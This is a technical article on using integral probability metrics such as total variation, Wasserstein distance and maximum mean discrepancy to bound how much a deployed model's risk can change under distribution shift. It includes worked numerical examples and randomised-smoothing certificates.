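# Integral probability metrics as bounds on the risk of deployed models under distribution shift

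## Risk, distribution shift and integral probability metrics

An integral probability metric (IPM) measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is the largest gap between a function's average under one distribution and its average under the other, taken over a fixed class of functions. IPMs began as theoretical tools in probability. In machine learning, they also limit how much a model's error can change when the data change. If the model's loss is one of the functions in the class, its average cannot differ between the two distributions by more than the IPM.

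A supervised model receives an input x, such as a customer's record or a chest X-ray, and predicts a label y, such as whether the customer will cancel or whether the patient has pneumonia. A loss function scores each prediction against the true label, in the simplest case with 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The model's risk is its expected loss over a distribution of inputs and labels. With the 0-or-1 loss, this is the error rate. Developers validate the model on a source distribution P, and in use its inputs and labels come from a deployment distribution Q. An operator would like to know the risk change, R(Q) − R(P).

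The developers can estimate R(P) from their labelled validation data. Estimating R(Q) requires labels from deployment, which arrive late or never. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes typical cases. A bank may learn of a fraud only when a customer reports it or a chargeback comes in, a subscription service recognises a lost customer only after a period of inactivity, and a borrower may default months after the lending decision. Such delays can prevent monitoring from detecting that a model has degraded. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulates a mental-health classifier with an alarm for falling precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct). When labels were instant, the alarm went off soon after the model began to degrade. With delays of months to years, which are realistic for mental-health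 outcomes, it never went off within the simulated period.

Inputs, however, arrive with every request, so operators monitor them. A change in the inputs may be harmful, or it may leave the risk within tolerance. Leest and colleagues point out that a failure that blanks out a whole group of columns might have little effect on a model, while a short delay in refreshing one other feature may badly degrade its performance. Alarms that treat every shift as harmful can lose operators' trust and lead to unnecessary retraining, as *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) mentions. Operators therefore want a way to convert a measured change in the inputs into a statement about risk, and an IPM bound is one way to do this.

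### Kinds of shift

How far we can trust the conversion depends on what has changed. A joint distribution of inputs and labels consists of the distribution of inputs, p(x), and the distribution of labels at each input, p(y|x).

Under covariate shift, only p(x) changes. Suppose the users of a music streaming service start listening less, but the cancellation rate at each level of activity stays the same. The model that predicts cancellations is then applied to more inactive users than before.

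Under label shift, by contrast, the share of each label changes, but the distribution of inputs given each label stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia detector trained in August, when 0.1% of the X-rays come from pneumonia patients. In January it flags 5% of patients. If the disease has spread but looks the same on an X-ray, this is label shift, and the true rate is probably above 5%, because training on so few cases biases the model against predicting pneumonia.

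Concept shift is a change in p(y|x), the relation between input and label. Leest and colleagues describe a data pipeline that fails to match some users of a streaming service to their listening records and fills in zeros. A recorded activity of zero used to indicate that a user was about to leave, but now it often belongs to a keen listener whose records are missing.

These categories overlap. A label shift usually also changes the probability of a label given the input, which makes it a concept shift as well. In Lipton and colleagues' epidemic, for example, a cough is stronger evidence of pneumonia than it was in summer. The exception is when the input fully determines the label. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that covariate shift and label shift can then hold together.

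Bounds that use only unlabelled inputs rest on covariate shift, since a concept shift can leave the inputs exactly as they were.

### The central inequality

Let g(x) be the pointwise expected loss: the average loss at input x over the labels that x can have. The averaging is needed because identical inputs can carry different labels, through label noise or hidden causes, a setting that Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, call stochastic labeling. Writing ℓ(x,y) for the loss, the risk change is

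R(Q) − R(P) = ∫∫ ℓ(x,y) · ( q(y|x) q(x) − p(y|x) p(x) ) dy dx.

The derivation in the University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 4* (2024), part of a course on trustworthy machine learning, proceeds from here in two steps. Covariate shift makes q(y|x) equal to p(y|x), so that factor comes out of the bracket. Integrating over y then turns the loss into g:

R(Q) − R(P) = ∫ g(x) · ( q(x) − p(x) ) dx = E_Q[g] − E_P[g].

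The labels have disappeared from the expression, except through g. Nobody knows g exactly, but one may know what sort of function it is: bounded, say, or free of sudden jumps. An IPM is built for that kind of knowledge. For a class F of functions, it is

D_F(P,Q) = sup |E_P[f] − E_Q[f]|, over all f in F,

where "sup" stands for the largest value, or the limit that the values approach. Müller (1997) proposed the name, in *Integral Probability Metrics and Their Generating Classes of Functions*, as more intuitive than the older "metrics with a ζ-structure", which Zolotarev had used in 1983.

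It remains to fit g into F. The loss constant c is the smallest number by which one must divide g to get a member of F. Then

|R(Q) − R(P)| = |E_Q[g] − E_P[g]| = c · |E_Q[g/c] − E_P[g/c]|

≤ c · D_F(P,Q).

The first line is arithmetic. The second holds because g/c belongs to F, so its gap cannot exceed the largest gap in F. *Adaptive Sequential Stochastic Optimization* (Wilson, Veeravalli and Nedić, 2016) uses the same argument to bound how fast the best solution of a learning problem can drift as its data change. The losses there already lie in F, so c = 1.

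An operator may add a constant to g before dividing, because this shifts both of its averages equally and leaves the gap between them unchanged. Müller made this precise with the maximal generator of an IPM, the set of all functions whose averages under P and Q differ by at most D_F(P,Q) for every pair P and Q. These are exactly the losses for which the inequality holds with a constant of 1, and they often form a much larger set than F.

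### Two numbers, and the choice of class

Applying the inequality requires both the distance D_F(P,Q) and the loss constant. The distance describes the data, and an operator can estimate it from unlabelled inputs. The constant describes the model together with its task, so it can't be determined from unlabelled inputs, however many there are. Neither number means much alone, because doubling every function in F doubles the distance and halves the constant, leaving the bound unchanged. A distance of 0.3 on a dashboard therefore gives no information about risk until it is combined with the constant.

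The choice of F therefore involves a trade-off. Enlarging F accommodates more losses, often with a smaller constant, but it can increase D_F and, as Müller proved, never reduces it. If F contains only constant functions, the distance is always zero, and the bound covers only models whose expected loss is the same at every input. If F contains every measurable function, the bound covers any loss, but Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009) show in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* that the distance is then infinite whenever P and Q differ. The ideal class would contain only g. Its IPM is the exact size of the risk change, but computing it requires E_Q[g], which is unknown because the labels are missing.

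Useful classes lie in between. Functions whose slope is at most 1 give the Wasserstein distance, and the unit ball of a function space defined by a kernel gives the maximum mean discrepancy. The simplest useful class consists of all functions with values from 0 to 1. Its IPM is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in probability that P and Q give to any event. Müller and some others use a version twice as large. For total variation, the loss constant depends only on the range of the loss. If g runs from a to b, the constant is b − a, and Müller's description of the maximal generator implies that no smaller constant works for all pairs of distributions. An error rate lies between 0 and 1, so c = 1 is always safe, and total variation is the only IPM that can be used without knowing more about the model.

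*Integral Probability Boundaries* (Kulynych and Asoodeh, 2026) gives a small example of how loose the bound can be. A population has three groups, with shares of 70%, 20% and 10% at validation and 40%, 20% and 40% in deployment. The classifier performs as well as before within each group, but the operator does not know the separate figures. The largest gap between validation and deployment averages comes from a function equal to 1 on the group that grew and 0 elsewhere, so the total variation is 0.3. A classifier with a validation performance of 0.5 then has a deployment performance between 0.2 and 0.8. For a validation performance of 0.7 or more, the upper limit is vacuous, because it reaches 1 and performance cannot exceed 100%.

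### When the distributions do not overlap

Many well-known measures of difference between distributions are φ-divergences rather than IPMs. A φ-divergence averages some function of the density ratio q(x)/p(x). The most familiar, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averages the logarithm of that ratio under Q. φ-divergences compare the two densities at each point separately and ignore how far apart the points are.

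The consequences appear when P and Q have separate supports, meaning that the regions containing their probability do not overlap. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) gives an example in which P is uniform on a vertical line segment in the plane and Q is uniform on a copy of that segment a distance θ to the side. For any nonzero θ, the density ratio is infinite everywhere on Q's segment, and so is the KL divergence. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of P and Q from their half-and-half mixture, is finite but at its maximum, log 2. Both divergences stay at these values as the segments approach each other and drop to zero only when the segments coincide. The Wasserstein distance between the segments is θ, so it shrinks as they approach.

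Total variation fails here as well, although it is an IPM. Sriperumbudur and colleagues proved that it is the only non-trivial distance that belongs to both families. The event "the point lies on P's segment" has probability 1 under P and 0 under Q, so the distance is 1, the largest value it can take. Total variation's class F admits functions that jump from 0 to 1 between neighbouring points, and one of these can always separate two supports that do not touch. The bound on an error rate is then vacuous, even if the inputs have moved only slightly.

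This is a practical concern because high-dimensional data such as images tend to lie on thin, lower-dimensional surfaces, and Arjovsky and colleagues argue that two such surfaces are unlikely to share more than a negligible part. A class of functions without sudden jumps avoids the problem, because a smooth function cannot change much over a short distance. But using such a class adds an assumption about the model, since someone has to establish that g is smooth and how smooth it is.

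### A running example

A case with one input and known formulas makes it possible to compare each bound with the truth. Let P be the normal distribution N(0,1), with mean 0 and variance 1, and let Q be N(0.5,1), so that deployment has moved the inputs half a standard deviation to the right. Let the pointwise expected loss be

g(x) = exp(−(x − 1)²/2).

This model is worst at x = 1, where its expected loss is 1. The loss falls to 0.61 one unit away on either side and to 0.14 two units away. For inputs from a normal distribution with mean m and variance 1, the risk is exp(−(m − 1)²/4)/√2, which gives 0.5507 under P and 0.6643 under Q. The true risk change is 0.114.

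The two bell curves cross at x = 0.25, halfway between their means. P puts 40.1% of its probability to the right of that point and Q puts 59.9% there. No event has a larger difference, so the total variation distance is 0.197. The values of g range from 0 to 1, so the loss constant is 1 and the risk can change by at most 0.197. An operator who knows only the validation risk and this distance can conclude that the deployment risk is at most 0.748.

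Going through the KL divergence gives a looser bound. The KL divergence here is 0.125, and Pinsker's inequality limits total variation to the square root of half that, or 0.25. *Information-Theoretic Causal Bounds under Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) uses the inequality for the same kind of conversion.

The total variation bound is about 1.7 times the true change because it must also hold for a much more abrupt loss than g, one that is 0 everywhere to the left of 0.25 and 1 everywhere to the right. The actual loss, g, rises gradually and falls again after x = 1, so a large shift can lower the risk. If the inputs had moved to a mean of 5, the total variation would be 0.988, close to its maximum, but the model's risk would have fallen to 0.013. The inequality limits the size of the risk change but not its sign, so a model can improve even when the distance is very large.

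## The Wasserstein bound: how far the data moved times how steep the loss is

The Wasserstein distance, W1, is the least work needed to reshape the source distribution P into the deployment distribution Q, where each distribution is a heap of earth with the same total mass. The work of moving some earth is its mass times the distance it travels. The French mathematician Gaspard Monge posed the underlying problem in 1781 with fortress earthworks in mind, and computer scientists call W1 the earth mover's distance.

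Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, define it through transport plans. A transport plan π is a joint distribution of pairs (x, x′), where x on its own has distribution P and x′ on its own has distribution Q. Each pair records where a piece of probability starts and where it ends up. The distance is then

W1(P,Q) = inf E_π[‖x − x′‖], over all transport plans π,

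where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between two inputs and "inf" stands for the smallest value, or the limit that the values approach. W1 has the same units as the inputs. If a model's only input is a customer's age, W1 is a number of years, and recording ages in months would make it twelve times larger.

In the running example, P is N(0,1) and Q is N(0.5,1). Moving every input 0.5 to the right turns P into Q, so W1 is at most 0.5. The function f(x) = x has an average of 0 under P and 0.5 under Q, and moving an input changes f by no more than the distance moved. Every plan must therefore move the inputs by at least 0.5 on average, so W1 is exactly 0.5.

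The same argument works for any function f with slope at most 1, meaning that |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖x − x′‖ for all pairs of inputs. For every transport plan,

E_Q[f] − E_P[f] = E_π[f(x′) − f(x)] ≤ E_π[‖x′ − x‖].

The gap between the averages of f can never exceed the cost of a plan. By the Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality theorem, the largest gap and the lowest cost are equal:

W1(P,Q) = sup |E_P[f] − E_Q[f]|, over all f with slope at most 1.

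The Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality theorem makes W1 an integral probability metric. Kantorovich and Rubinstein proved it for distributions with bounded support, and later proofs cover unbounded support.

To read the theorem in economic terms, let f(x) be the price of earth at x. If the prices at any two places differ by no more than the cost of transport between them, a merchant who buys heap P, moves it to form heap Q and sells it cannot make a profit. The theorem also implies that some prices meeting this condition let the merchant break even, or come arbitrarily close.

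### From a transport plan to a bound on risk

For the class of functions with slope at most 1, the loss constant is the Lipschitz constant L of the pointwise expected loss g, which is the steepest rate at which g changes. (In general, L is finite only if the label probabilities, as well as the model's outputs, change gradually with x.) The central inequality then gives |R(Q) − R(P)| ≤ L · W1(P,Q) at once. Deriving it again from a transport plan takes longer but shows where the bound becomes loose. Let π be the cheapest plan. Then

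|R(Q) − R(P)| = |E_Q[g] − E_P[g]|

= |E_π[g(x′) − g(x)]|

≤ E_π[|g(x′) − g(x)|]

≤ E_π[L · ‖x′ − x‖]

= L · W1(P,Q).

The first line uses covariate shift. The second holds because x has distribution P and x′ has distribution Q. The third removes cancellation by counting a fall in loss at one input as a rise. The fourth replaces the slope of g along every path with its steepest slope. The last uses the definition of W1.

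In the running example, g(x) = exp(−(x − 1)²/2) is steepest at x = 0 and x = 2, where its slope has size e^(−1/2), or 0.607. The bound is 0.607 × 0.5 = 0.303, while the true risk change is 0.114. About 77% of the inputs start to the left of 0.75, and the move to the right brings them closer to the peak of the loss at x = 1, which adds 0.154 to the risk. The other 23% end up further from the peak, which subtracts 0.040. Counting both effects as increases gives 0.194, and replacing the actual slopes with the steepest one raises this to 0.303.

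Total variation gave a tighter bound here, 0.197, but which bound is tighter depends on how spread out the inputs are. Suppose P and Q keep their means of 0 and 0.5 but have a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1. They then hardly overlap, so the total variation is 0.988 and its bound is almost useless. W1 is still 0.5, so the Wasserstein bound is still 0.303. The true risk change is 0.273, because the shift moves nearly every input across the steep part of g between 0 and 0.5.

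Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, apply the bound to the decision of whether to replace a deployed model with one trained on newer, shifted data. In their example, developers update a medical-imaging model from Hospital A with scans from Hospital B's new machines, and the new model must not do worse on Hospital A's patients. They bound the difference between the two models' risks on the source data by a sum of terms, including the new model's Lipschitz constant times the W1 distance between the old and new inputs. Other terms cover how much the models' outputs differ and how far each model's risk departs from its average training loss. Because the exact Lipschitz constant of a large network can't be computed, they use a high quantile of the loss's gradient on held-out data instead, such as the 99th percentile. Their guarantee holds only if this substitute is at least as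 large as the true constant.

A simpler score, built from the model-change and data-shift terms, correlated strongly with the actual change in risk on synthetic and image benchmarks. This is good evidence that the score can rank proposed updates by how risky they are, but weaker evidence for the bound itself, because a score can rank updates well even if its values are far too large or too small.

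### The worst risk within a given distance

Suppose an operator knows P, and knows that Q lies within a distance ε of it, but knows nothing else about Q. The bound limits the risk to R(P) + Lε. Whether any Q comes close to that figure is a question for distributionally robust optimisation, a field that looks for decisions that hold up under the worst of a set of plausible distributions. The central result is a formula for the worst risk:

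sup R(Q), over all Q with W1(P,Q) ≤ ε,

= inf { λε + E_P[ sup_y ( g(y) − λ‖y − x‖ ) ] }, over all λ ≥ 0.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn derived it for a P that consists of finitely many data points and for losses that are the maximum of several concave functions. *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (Blanchet and Murthy, 2016) proves it for very general input spaces and transport costs, provided that g takes its higher value wherever it jumps. *Path-Space Model Risk via Signature-Induced Optimal Transport* (2026) extends it to several transport costs at once, each with its own budget.

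The number λ is a penalty per unit of distance. For a source input x, the inner expression is the highest value, over all destinations y, of the loss at y minus λ times the distance from x to y. A plan's average loss equals its average penalized loss plus λ times its average distance. Since that average distance is at most ε, no permitted plan's average loss can exceed the total in the curly brackets, whatever the value of λ. The hard part of the theorem is that, at the best λ, this total equals the supremum of the average loss over permitted plans. The right-hand side involves only P, so a search over one number replaces a search over every distribution near P.

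Two values of λ give familiar results. If λ = L, moving an input never raises g by more than the penalty for the move, so every input can stay where it is, and the formula gives the Lipschitz bound, R(P) + Lε. If λ = 0, there is no penalty, so every input moves to the worst point, and the formula gives the maximum of g. A value between 0 and L can give a tighter bound than either.

In the running example with ε = 0.5, the optimal multiplier on distance moved is about 0.45 and the worst risk is 0.816. The Lipschitz bound is 0.854, and the actual deployment risk is 0.664. In the worst distribution, all the inputs between about −1.3 and 0.49 have moved to 0.49, and those between 1.51 and 3.3 have moved to 1.51, on the other side of the peak. Inputs closer to the peak stay put because the loss rises too slowly there, and inputs further away stay because they would have to move too far for the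 increase in loss they would gain. Hardly any real change in data would look like this, but a bound that uses only W1 has to allow for it.

For one family of losses, the worst risk is exactly R(P) + Lε. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn proved this for losses that are convex, meaning that they never curve downwards, when the input space has no limits. To see how it comes about, suppose that every source input is at 0 and the loss is max(0, x − 1), which is zero up to x = 1 and then climbs with slope 1. Moving all the inputs by a small ε changes nothing. Moving only a fraction ε/ρ of them, but as far as a distant point ρ, uses the same budget and produces a risk of

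(ε/ρ) · (ρ − 1) = ε − ε/ρ.

As ρ grows, this approaches ε, which equals L · ε, though no single distribution reaches it. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) describes the same mechanism for convex Lipschitz losses, where the worst case comes from moving a tiny fraction of the inputs extremely far away.

If the loss grows faster than distance, the worst-case risk has no finite limit. With the squared loss x², moving a fraction ε/ρ of the inputs from 0 to ρ gives a risk of ερ, which grows without limit as ρ increases. For example, an average movement of 0.01 could come from one input in 100,000 moving from 0 to 1,000, which would raise the risk by 10. A W1 bound on squared error therefore needs a limit on the range of the inputs.

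Error rates are bounded, and a bounded function on an unlimited space can't be convex unless it is constant. *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness* (Cranko, Shi and colleagues, 2020) shows that for non-convex losses, R(P) + Lε is still a valid upper limit but may be too high. The paper bounds the excess by comparing the loss with its convex envelope, the highest convex function that nowhere exceeds it. For a bounded loss on an unlimited space, the envelope is flat and the bound on the excess is the whole of Lε, so it gives no information. The excess can be that large, because if all of P already sits at the peak of the loss, no movement can raise the risk.

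It can also be small, as in the running example, where it is 0.038. Cranko and colleagues generated 100 random classifiers from Gaussian kernels on images of handwritten digits, and compared the Lipschitz figure with the risk that an attacker could cause by altering each image slightly. The two were close, but those classifiers are smooth by construction, which makes them a favourable case. The same paper also slightly relaxes the bound's main requirement by requiring L to hold only over the region where inputs can occur, such as images with pixel values between 0 and 1.

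### Why error rates break the bound

Many operators care most about the error rate, but L is usually infinite for the corresponding 0-or-1 loss. The model's prediction switches at the decision boundary, so the loss can jump between inputs that are arbitrarily close together. With two classes, averaging over labels removes this jump only where the classes are equally likely. If 90% of inputs near a point on the boundary belong to the first class, for example, the expected error is 10% on the side where the model predicts that class and 90% on the other side.

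Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give an extreme example. All source inputs are at 0, where the loss is 0, and the loss is 1 everywhere to the right. Moving the inputs even slightly to the right raises the error rate from 0 to 100%.

Blanchet and Murthy's formula still gives the exact worst case for any given P and ε. Let A be the region where the model is wrong. The worst distribution comes from moving the inputs nearest to A just far enough to enter it, then working outwards until the average distance moved reaches ε. If the farthest inputs moved started at a distance u from A, the worst error rate is the probability, under P, that an input lies within u of A.

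Suppose the inputs follow N(0,1) and the model is wrong whenever x is 2 or more, which gives an error rate of 2.3%. In the worst distribution within ε = 0.1, every input between 0.94 and 2 moves to 2, and the error rate rises to 17.4%. Moving every input to the right by 0.1 shifts the distribution just as far but raises the error rate only to 2.9%.

This calculation requires the distance from each input to the nearest error. For image classifiers, that distance is often tiny, as adversarial examples show. These are images with small, deliberate alterations that a person doesn't notice but that cause a network to misclassify them. Where such images lie close to most of the data, most correct predictions become errors under the worst distribution, even when ε is small.

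Replacing the error rate with a smooth loss, such as the cross-entropy used in training, removes the jump but may not help much. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) points out that the Lipschitz constants of deep networks become extremely large.

### Randomising the inputs

Kumar and colleagues solve the problem by changing the model. When an input x arrives, their model first replaces it with a random variation x′ from a smoothing distribution S(x), such as x plus Gaussian noise, and then classifies x′. Let h(x′,y) be 1 if the classifier gives x′ the correct label y and 0 if it does not. The randomised model's accuracy at x is the average

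h̄(x,y) = E[h(x′,y)], with x′ from S(x).

Although h jumps, h̄ changes gradually, because two neighbouring inputs produce almost the same random variations.

The theorem needs a function ψ that limits how fast the variations diverge. If d(x₁,x₂) is the distance between two inputs, then ψ must satisfy

TV(S(x₁), S(x₂)) ≤ ψ(d(x₁,x₂)),

where TV is total variation, and ψ must be increasing and concave, so that it never curves upwards. The conclusion is that a shift of Wasserstein distance at most ε changes the randomised model's accuracy by at most ψ(ε).

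The proof again follows a transport plan. Take a plan π that moves the inputs by at most ε on average and leaves each input's label as it was. Consider one pair, in which x₁ moves to x₂ and both have the label y. The accuracies h̄(x₁,y) and h̄(x₂,y) are averages of the same function, with values from 0 to 1, under the two smoothing distributions. The total variation bound therefore applies to them:

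|h̄(x₁,y) − h̄(x₂,y)| ≤ TV(S(x₁), S(x₂)) ≤ ψ(d(x₁,x₂)).

Averaging over all pairs in the plan gives

|change in accuracy| ≤ E_π[ψ(d(x₁,x₂))] ≤ ψ(E_π[d(x₁,x₂)]) ≤ ψ(ε).

The middle step uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a concave function is at most the function's value at the average. The last step holds because ψ is increasing.

For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, ψ(ε) = erf(ε/(2√2σ)), where erf is the error function. This is the total variation between two normal distributions with standard deviation σ whose centres are ε apart. The two bell curves in the running example are half a standard deviation apart and have a total variation of 0.197, so if the inputs move by σ/2 on average, accuracy can fall by at most 19.7 percentage points. The limit is 4.0 points for an average movement of σ/10 and 38.3 points for σ. The number of input dimensions doesn't affect these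 limits, because the noise is the same in every direction and the total variation depends only on the distance between the centres.

For small shifts, ψ(ε) is about 0.4ε/σ, so 0.4/σ replaces the Lipschitz constant, which was an unknown property of the network. The operator sets the new constant by choosing σ, without any assumptions about the network.

The guarantee covers only the randomised model, however, so the operator has to deploy that model and accept its lower accuracy. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) describes the general trade-off in smoothing, where noise with a higher variance makes a model more robust but reduces its ordinary accuracy. A larger σ therefore gives a guarantee that starts lower but declines more slowly.

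### Certificates for recoloured photographs

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They measured distance by the size of the transformation, because a change of lighting alters every pixel and would count as an enormous movement if measured pixel by pixel. For colour, the transformation multiplies the red, green and blue channels by powers of two, with the three exponents given by a vector, and then rescales the image to its usual maximum. The distance between two images is the length of the shortest vector that turns one into the other, and it is infinite if none does. Doubling the red in every photograph relative to the other channels thus gives a distance of at most 1.

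The noise also acts on these numbers rather than on the pixels. The method still works as long as applying two transformations in a row has the same effect as adding their numbers and applying a single transformation. The table shows how much accuracy each version of the randomised model can lose. The values for Gaussian colour noise and for brightness follow from the noise levels used to compare certified accuracy with the measured accuracy of ordinary networks.

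| Change in the images | Random variation | Largest fall in accuracy, ψ(ε) | At ε = 1 | At ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour balance | Gaussian, σ = 10 | erf(ε/28.3) | 4.0 points | 11.9 points |
| Colour balance | Keep one random channel | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hue | Rotate hue by a random angle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brightness and saturation | Uniform, width 12 | ε/12, up to 1 | 8.3 points | 25.0 points |

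Hue is an angle on a colour wheel. If the model rotates it by a uniformly random angle, the result has the same distribution whatever the original hue was, so the noisy versions of a photograph and its hue-shifted copy are identical in distribution and ψ is 0. The best model of this kind had a certified accuracy of 87.9% for any hue shift. For colour balance, keeping one channel at random, scaling it to full intensity and setting the others to zero had the same effect, and gave 87.1% for any colour shift. Both models are unaffected by these shifts because they discard information, so any resulting loss of accuracy is already present at validation and the shift adds nothing to it.

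All the certificates start from a 99.9% lower confidence limit on the randomised model's accuracy on source data. Computing a certificate from 100,000 samples took about 25 seconds. In use, the model needs only one random variation for each input, so it runs about as fast as the original network.

Kumar and colleagues also applied random colour, hue and brightness changes to the images and measured the accuracy of networks without the randomisation step. The certified accuracy, which is guaranteed for every shift of a given size, was often higher than an ordinary network's accuracy on these random shifts. For small shifts, it was also reasonably close to the accuracy of a network trained on noisy images, and for hue the two were almost equal.

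The same theorem covers an attacker who alters images by ε on average, measured in pixels, because the altered images are within W1 distance ε of the originals. This holds even if the attacker concentrates the changes on the most vulnerable images. Earlier certificates for smoothed models assumed a fixed limit on the change to each image.

### What the distance leaves out

Kumar and colleagues define the distance between two labelled examples as infinite if their labels differ, so inputs may move but keep their labels. This is natural for recolouring, since a photograph of a ship still shows a ship when its colours change. Cranko and colleagues also make this distance infinite in one version of their result.

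If the plan cannot change labels, the class proportions cannot change either. Suppose a larger share of a pneumonia detector's patients are sick in January than in August. No plan can turn one set of labelled examples into the other without changing some labels, so the distance is infinite and the Gaussian guarantee is vacuous. Unlabelled inputs may not reveal the problem. Their W1 distance can be small because the plan that moves them least can pair a healthy patient's X-ray with a sick patient's.

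Under the transformation distances, two different photographs are infinitely far apart unless one is a recoloured version of the other, so an operator can't obtain ε by comparing a validation sample with a batch of new images. The certificates are better suited to hypothetical questions, such as how far accuracy could fall if new cameras altered colours by no more than a certain amount on average.

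Later research on smoothing has mainly improved certificates for single inputs, which guarantee that a prediction will not change if its input moves less than a distance r. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) uses a diffusion model to remove the noise from each image before classification. The denoiser itself causes the covariate shift in the title, because its errors produce images unlike those the classifier was trained on. Training the classifier on the most damaging of these errors raised certified accuracy at r = 1.25 to 92.0%, from 89.8% for the best earlier method.

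Such certificates do imply a bound for whole distributions. Suppose a model classifies a fraction c of source inputs correctly, each with a certificate of radius r. If inputs keep their labels and move by ε on average, at most a fraction ε/r of all inputs can move a distance of r or more, so deployment accuracy is at least c − ε/r. With c = 92.0% and r = 1.25, an average movement of 0.125 leaves an accuracy of at least 82.0%.

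## The maximum mean discrepancy bound: comparing averages in a kernel space

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the IPM over a class of smooth functions for which the largest gap has an exact formula, built from the average similarity between pairs of inputs. Computing it therefore doesn't require searching for an optimal transport plan, as computing a Wasserstein distance does. However, the MMD bound places a stricter condition on the loss. The expected loss g must belong to a particular space of functions, and for many real models it does not.

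### Kernels and the functions they generate

A kernel k(x, x′) is a function that scores how similar two inputs are. The most common one is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2σ²)),

where the width σ sets the scale. Identical inputs score 1, inputs one width apart score 0.61, and inputs three widths apart score 0.01. A kernel must be symmetric and positive definite, which means that the sum of cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs is never negative, whatever the inputs xᵢ and the weights cᵢ. The inputs need not be numbers: Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, mention kernels for text strings, graphs and molecules.

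Fixing one of the two inputs turns the kernel into a function of the other. For the Gaussian kernel, k(·, z) is a bump of height 1 centred at z. Adding up bumps with positive or negative weights gives functions of the form

f = a₁k(·, z₁) + … + aₙk(·, zₙ).

These sums, together with their limits, make up the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). It has an inner product, which works like the dot product between two arrows and follows from one rule: the inner product of two bumps is the similarity of their centres, ⟨k(·, z), k(·, z′)⟩ = k(z, z′). The length of f is its RKHS norm, ‖f‖ = √⟨f, f⟩. The same rule gives the reproducing property,

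⟨f, k(·, x)⟩ = f(x),

so the value of f at x is its inner product with the bump at x.

The norm measures roughness as well as size. With a kernel of width 1, a bump of height 1 and width 1 has norm 1. Narrowing the bump to width 0.8 while keeping its height raises the norm to 1.10, and narrowing it to 0.72 raises the norm to 1.64. At a width of 0.707 or less, the norm is infinite, so the bump is no longer in the space. Kanagawa and colleagues explain this with the Fourier transform, which splits a function into waves of different frequencies. For the Gaussian kernel, the squared norm adds up the energy of f at every frequency ω, weighted by a factor proportional to exp(σ²ω²/2). Fine detail consists of high frequencies, so it greatly increases the norm.

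A small norm also rules out steep slopes. *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022) shows that |f(x) − f(x′)| is at most ‖f‖ times the length of k(·, x) − k(·, x′). The norm is therefore a kind of Lipschitz constant, with that length as the distance between inputs. For the Gaussian kernel, this distance is at most ‖x − x′‖/σ and approaches √2 as the inputs move farther apart.

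### From averages to a distance

Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, represent a whole distribution by a single function in the RKHS, its mean embedding:

μ_P(t) = E_P[k(x, t)].

This is the average of the bumps centred on the inputs from P. Averaging both sides of the reproducing property over P gives E_P[f] = ⟨f, μ_P⟩ for every f in the space, and the same holds for Q. Therefore

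E_Q[f] − E_P[f] = ⟨f, μ_Q − μ_P⟩.

The MMD is the largest such gap over the unit ball of the RKHS, which contains the functions with norm at most 1. Among arrows of length 1, the one with the largest inner product with a given arrow points the same way, and the inner product is then the given arrow's length. The MMD is therefore the distance between the two embeddings, ‖μ_Q − μ_P‖. Multiplying out its square gives the formula

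MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where x and x′ are independent inputs from P, and y and y′ are independent inputs from Q. The distance is large when inputs resemble others from their own distribution more than they resemble inputs from the other one.

In the running example, P is N(0,1) and Q is N(0.5,1). With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, the average similarity is 0.5774 between two inputs from the same distribution and 0.5538 between an input from P and one from Q. The squared MMD is 2 × (0.5774 − 0.5538) = 0.0471, so the MMD is 0.217. In practice, an operator averages over pairs of sampled inputs, which adds sampling error.

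### The bound and the angle behind it

If g is in the RKHS, then g/‖g‖ is in the unit ball, so the loss constant is ‖g‖ and

|R(Q) − R(P)| ≤ ‖g‖ · MMD(P,Q).

Anjidani and colleagues offer this inequality as an alternative to their Wasserstein term, and Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, evaluate a related bound on image classifiers. Behind the inequality is an exact identity. An inner product is the product of two lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so

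R(Q) − R(P) = ⟨g, μ_Q − μ_P⟩ = ‖g‖ · MMD(P,Q) · cos θ.

Here θ is the angle between g and the witness function, which is μ_Q − μ_P scaled to norm 1. The witness function is the member of the unit ball that attains the largest gap, and its graph shows where the distributions differ. Gretton and colleagues plot it for a normal distribution and a Laplace distribution with the same mean and variance. The function has one sign in the centre and the tails, where the Laplace density is higher, and the opposite sign in between.

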